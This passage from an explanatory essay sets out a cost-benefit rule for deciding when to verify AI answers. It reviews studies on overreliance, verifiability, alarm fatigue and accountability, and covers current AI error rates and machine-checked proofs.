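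A quick reading can also make most full checks unnecessary. Suppose the first owner finds 60% of wrong answers suspicious, and 5% of right ones. About 20% of the suspicious answers are then wrong, so checking one is worth about $18. Fewer than 1% of the others are wrong, so checking one of those is worth only 77 cents. She should now spend $1 on a full check only when an answer is suspicious, which is about 6% of the time, although her opinion of the chatbot as a whole hasn't changed. O'Brien and colleagues cite a study of 22 professional data analysts who worked in a roughly similar way, first looking at what the AI had done, then turning to whether the results made sense once something looked wrong.

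### What does a skipped check reveal?

A researcher can also use the rule in reverse. Someone who follows it and skips a check must believe that the error rate, 1 − r, is at most c/(dL). The table shows this upper limit for three values of c.

| | 10-cent check | $1 check | $5 check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake costs $100, check catches 90% | 0.11% | 1.1% | 5.6% |
| Mistake costs $100, check catches 20% | 0.5% | 5% | 25% |
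| Mistake costs $10, check catches 90% | 1.1% | 11% | 56% |

In the top row, a person who skips the 10-cent check must think at most about 1 answer in 900 is wrong, while a person who skips the $5 check may think as many as 1 in 18 are wrong. Skipping a cheap check is therefore much better evidence of trust. In the bottom row, even someone who thinks the chatbot is wrong half the time will skip the $5 check.

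The man with the two medicines had several possible reasons for not opening the link, and most of them fit into the rule. A crying child or a paywall makes checking harder, which raises c. If he can't understand a pharmacology paper, he has little chance of catching an error, so d is low, and if the link is dead, d is zero. If he asked out of curiosity and will take neither medicine, a wrong answer would do him almost no harm, so L is small. Only r concerns how reliable he thinks the chatbot is. Loi and colleagues require a fixed context for comparisons of trust, which here means that the two people being compared must face the same c, d and L.

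Researchers could estimate r more closely by offering checks at several prices. Someone who pays $1 for a check but refuses to pay $5 believes the error rate is between 1.1% and 5.6%. If she also pays $2 but not $3, the range narrows to between 2.2% and 3.3%. The researchers would have to set the loss from a mistake and tell participants how often a check catches one. The estimate would still be wrong for people who check out of habit or who dislike risk, because they may pay for a check that isn't worth its price under the rule.

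### Experiments that change the cost

Ezer, Fisk and Rogers (2008) had 16 people aged 18 to 28 and 16 people aged 65 to 74 do a counting task with an imperfect decision aid. They varied the cost of an error and the cost of verifying the aid's answer. They measured reliance by how often people agreed with the aid without counting for themselves, which is close to measuring how often people skipped the check.

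People relied on the aid less when errors cost more, as the rule predicts, and younger people adjusted more than older people. According to the abstract, people relied on the aid more when verification cost less. Unless this is a wording error, it contradicts the rule. Participants also tended to rely on the aid too little, so people may make checks they don't need.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. For each maze, the AI suggested one of four possible exits, and it was right 80% of the time. Some people saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the path to the suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall, so a person could find the mistake by following it instead of solving the maze.

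| What the researchers changed | How often people accepted a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|
| Used a medium maze instead of an easy one, with no path shown | More often |
| Highlighted the path in an easy or medium maze | No clear change |
| Highlighted the path in a hard maze | Less often |
| Described the path in words ("left, up, right") instead of highlighting it | More often |
| Turned the path blue after it went through a wall | Never, among 15 people |
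| Paid 50 cents for each correct answer instead of 1 cent | Less often |

These results fit the rule well. A highlighted path saves a lot of work in a large maze but very little in a small one, where the exit is easy to find without help. The written directions were so tiresome to follow that people who got them did no better than people who saw no path.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to keep trust from affecting the results by not giving the AI a human character, not stating its accuracy, and not telling people during the main task which answers were right. But they recruited the people who saw written directions or a blue path separately from those who saw the ordinary highlighted path, so these groups may have started with different opinions of AI.

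The displays may also have changed people's trust during the task. Someone who sees a highlighted path go through a wall learns that the AI makes mistakes, and may then examine its next suggestion more closely. The bonus experiment is less open to both objections, because each participant worked for both the high and the low bonus with the same type of AI help. The 50-cent bonus gave them more to lose from a mistake without giving them a new reason to distrust the AI.

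The researchers recorded which answers people accepted, but not whether they had checked them. A person might trace a path halfway across a large maze, lose her place and accept the suggestion. In the data, this would look the same as accepting it at once. Turning the path blue also makes an error almost impossible to miss, so it probably makes checks more likely to succeed, as well as easier.

In the last of the five experiments, 76 people chose between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits (10 cents) and also seeing the path, either highlighted or as written directions, for fewer credits. After each choice, the researchers adjusted the lower payment to approach the amount at which the person would find the two options equally attractive. In medium mazes, people gave up about 19 more credits (about 2 cents) for a highlighted path than for written directions, which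 were harder to check.

### Answers that are easy to check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps people decide whether to follow an AI only as far as it lets them verify the answer. It compares a good explanation to the solution of a hard puzzle. You may have to try a huge number of combinations to find out whether a map can be coloured with three colours so that no neighbouring countries match, but if someone gives you a coloured map, you only have to check each border.

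Many explanations don't make an AI's answer easier to check. An AI that labels a hotel review as fake may highlight the words that influenced it most, but the reader still can't tell from them whether the reviewer stayed at the hotel. If the AI answers a factual question and shows a passage from a trustworthy source, she can read the answer there.

Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier studies and note whether a person working with the AI did better than either the person or the AI alone. In their judgment, the AI's explanations let the person verify its answer in only five of the tasks, and the pair did better in all five. The pair did better in only three of the other 24. In those three, people who saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence also did better, so the explanations may not have been the reason.

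Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the studies had reported their results, which weakens the evidence for this pattern. One of the five successes is the maze research by Vasconcelos and colleagues, so the two papers aren't independent evidence. An explanation may also let people verify one answer but not the opposite one. For example, a path without gaps proves that a maze has a way out, but a path through a wall doesn't prove that it has none.

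Code can be easier to check when the editor displays what the program is doing. An editor with *live programming* shows the values of a program's variables next to each line and updates them as the programmer types, so she doesn't have to run the code or add commands to print them. In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023) gave eight programmers such an editor and nine others a version with a Run button.

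For each of two tasks, the programmers had ten minutes and five AI suggestions to choose from. The first task was to find the most common pair of letters in a text, breaking ties alphabetically. None of the suggestions was fully correct. Three programmers with the Run button accepted code that handled ties wrongly. One of them never ran it, and another relied partly on a comment in the code that correctly described how to handle ties. In the second task, two suggestions were correct, but three programmers with the Run button ran out of time before they finished judging the suggestions. Slow checks can therefore also keep people from using good output.

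None of the eight programmers with live programming failed in either of these ways, while five of the nine with the Run button failed at least once. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant in either task (p = .206). A comparison by person gives p = .03, but Ferdowsi and colleagues didn't report this test, and a low p-value is less convincing when the test is chosen after seeing the results.

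The programmers with live programming also spent less time looking at the panel of suggestions, 14% of the second task compared with 30% for the others. They had probably replaced a slow check with a quicker and better one, but a researcher who measured checking by reading time would have concluded that they checked less.

Both sets of experiments are old by the standards of AI. Their age matters little for the maze experiments, because the researchers simulated the AI and decided when it would be wrong. It matters more for the programming experiments, because Ferdowsi and colleagues used a model that only suggested code. An agent can now run the code and correct some of its mistakes before a programmer sees it, and the remaining mistakes may be harder to notice in a display of values.

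More recent work suggests that making checking easy is not always enough to get people to check, since the hurried users of *PaperTrail* paid little attention to the evidence it showed them.

### Busy people and doubtful alarms

The burden of checking includes the work a person neglects while doing it. In 2014 Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek published four experiments on alarms, with 256 participants in total. In the first, participants could not check whether an alarm was genuine. When half or more of the alarms were false, most participants left a significant number unanswered, a pattern psychologists call the *cry-wolf effect*.

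In the second experiment, people could check each alarm against other information, and the cry-wolf effect shrank dramatically, even though the alarms were no more reliable than before. Someone who ignores an alarm she can't check may trust it as little as someone who checks it before responding.

The third experiment made checking more laborious, but people still benefited from being able to check. In the fourth, the workload from other tasks affected the result. The results may differ because the extra effort in the third experiment was small compared with what people stood to lose. If a check is worth $1.80, raising its cost from 10 cents to 50 cents shouldn't change anyone's decision. A person who has to neglect a second task for every check can lose much more.

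### Accountability and sleep loss

People have more to lose from a mistake when they have to answer for it, even if the harm to others is the same. In 2000 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported an experiment in which 181 students worked with an automated aid. Students accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors than students who were not accountable. The accountable students may have trusted the aid just as much but checked the evidence because they expected to have to justify their decisions.

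*Check the box!*, a 2023 paper on choosing job applicants with the help of AI, compares three groups. One received general information about the system, another was told that the system could make errors, and the third was told that they were responsible for the decision. Under the checking rule, the warning about errors should lower people's estimate of r, and the reminder of responsibility should raise L.

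| First task, average per person | General information | Warning about errors | Reminder of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks on second-level details | 12.5 | 22.1 | 14.5 |
| Time on second-level details | 48 seconds | 74 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Time on the rest of the second level | 234 seconds | 121 seconds | 207 seconds |

People who saw the warning looked at more of the details, while the reminder of responsibility made little difference. Being told they are responsible may affect people less than expecting to explain a decision to someone. Results varied widely within each group. The warned group also spent much less time on the rest of the second level, so a researcher who measured only total time would have concluded that the warning reduced checking.

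Operators in one study checked more when they were tired, even though tiredness should make checking feel like more effort. Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology had 32 engineering students work with a diagnostic aid in AutoCAMS, the life-support simulation, once during the day and once at night after more than 20 hours awake.

At night, the students opened 97% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92% during the day. They also took about three seconds longer to order a repair. The aid gave its only wrong diagnosis at the end of the second session. Seven of the 16 students whose second session was during the day followed it, compared with one of the 16 whose second session was at night.

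The tired students may have trusted themselves less and checked more carefully to guard against their own mistakes. Clicking through the readings may also have helped them stay awake. The extra care made the work more demanding, as at night they rated it as more effortful and responded more slowly to a secondary task. A tired operator in a busier control room might not have enough spare attention to compensate in this way.

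Skipped readings also mattered more in this experiment than in some earlier AutoCAMS studies. During the day, students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened 61.5% of the readings they needed to test it, while those who rejected it had opened all of them.

### How reliable is AI now?

The checking rule uses a person's own estimate of r, but whether it is wise to skip a check depends on the system's actual reliability, which varies greatly between current AI systems and between subjects.

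*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physicists. A leading expert could typically solve one in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra, working as an agent that could search the web and write programs, got 49 of the 50 right, for less than $3 each on average. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model that anyone can download, got 54% right under the same conditions.

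People get much worse answers to some apparently simpler questions. In November 2026, NPR reported on a test of seven chatbots in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*. In October, just before the US midterm elections, 14% of their answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface.

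The table shows what a check would be worth at each of these error rates if a mistake cost $100 and a check caught 90% of mistakes.

| | Wrong answers | Value of a check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra, physics calculations | 2% | $1.80 |
| ChatGPT, voting logistics | about 10% | about $9 |
| All seven chatbots, voting logistics | 14% | $12.60 |
| Claude, voting logistics | about 33% | about $30 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, physics calculations | 46% | $41.40 |

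Checks also differ in how long they take. A voter can look up a deadline on an official website in a minute or two, and she may be unable to vote if she misses it, so she should nearly always check. A physicist may need a whole day to repeat a calculation by hand. If that check would catch 90% of errors, it is worthwhile for an answer from GPT-6-Astra only if an error would waste more than about 56 days of work. For an answer from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the threshold is two and a half days.

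These figures are rough, because one mistake in 50 calculations is statistically compatible with a true error rate of almost 11%. At that rate, the physicist should check the work when an error would waste more than about ten days. The problems were also clearly stated and had definite answers. Chandra and colleagues point out that choosing the right question and turning it into a calculation are separate parts of a physicist's job, so a score of 98% is no reason to accept the agent's opinion about which question to study.

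When an AI is this accurate, the person checking it may be wrong more often than the AI. Even a careful check can reject a right answer if the question is ambiguous. Chandra and colleagues found that two of their problems left some conventions open, and their grading key allows for the different choices the agents made. The simple rule ignores the risk of rejecting a right answer. Let f be the chance that a check wrongly rejects a right answer, and M the loss when that happens. The value of a check, before its cost, becomes

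(1 − r)·d·L − r·f·M

With the shop owner's figures, f = 2% and M = $100, this is $1.80 − $1.96, or −$0.16, so she would do better not to check than to check and always believe her own result. She can avoid most of this loss by checking again whenever she and the chatbot disagree, although that makes checking more expensive.

A person who uses several systems therefore needs different checking habits for each, and a general opinion of AI is a poor guide to what those habits should be. The physicist who accepts most of GPT-6-Astra's calculations after a quick look would be careless to treat DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's the same way.

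### Proofs that a computer checks

Chandra and colleagues note that AI agents have solved important open problems in mathematics, sometimes for people with no formal mathematical expertise. Someone without that expertise has almost no chance of finding a subtle mistake in a long proof. Her d in the checking rule is therefore close to zero, and reading the proof is hardly worth any effort, however much she doubts it.

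A *machine-checked proof* can solve this problem. A mathematician or an AI writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean. A program called a *proof checker* then uses fixed rules to test whether each step follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier steps, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't. This check doesn't require judging whether the author is reliable.

Suppose an AI writes ten formal proofs of a theorem and a proof checker rejects nine. A reader can accept the tenth without looking at it, even though she has just seen that the AI is usually wrong. A log would record that she never opened the proof, but that is weak evidence of how much she trusts the AI. She is trusting the proof checker, and that trust is much easier to justify because the checker's central part can be a fairly small program that specialists have examined and that runs on thousands of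 other proofs.

People still have to check that the formal theorem means what they think it means. For example, a programmer might ask an AI for a program that sorts a list, along with a proof that it works. If the formal statement requires only that the output be in the right order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, so the proof would be valid even though the program is useless. The statement should also require that the output contain the same items as the input.

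The reader also needs to check that the proof doesn't assume what it is supposed to show. Lean lets authors leave gaps in a proof, though it warns about them, and lets them add unproved assumptions as axioms. A reader can use Lean to list the axioms a theorem depends on, which takes seconds.

Reading the statement and definitions is usually far quicker than reading the whole proof, though it still takes skill. The share of the text a person opens can be a misleading measure of how carefully they checked. Someone who studies ten lines of definitions and skips 5,000 lines of proof may have checked very thoroughly, yet by this measure they would look less careful than someone who scrolls through all 5,000 lines without understanding the definitions and so has hardly checked anything.

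This method works only for claims that follow from definitions and axioms. A proof checker can confirm that a program sorts every list correctly, but it can't confirm a polling station's closing time.
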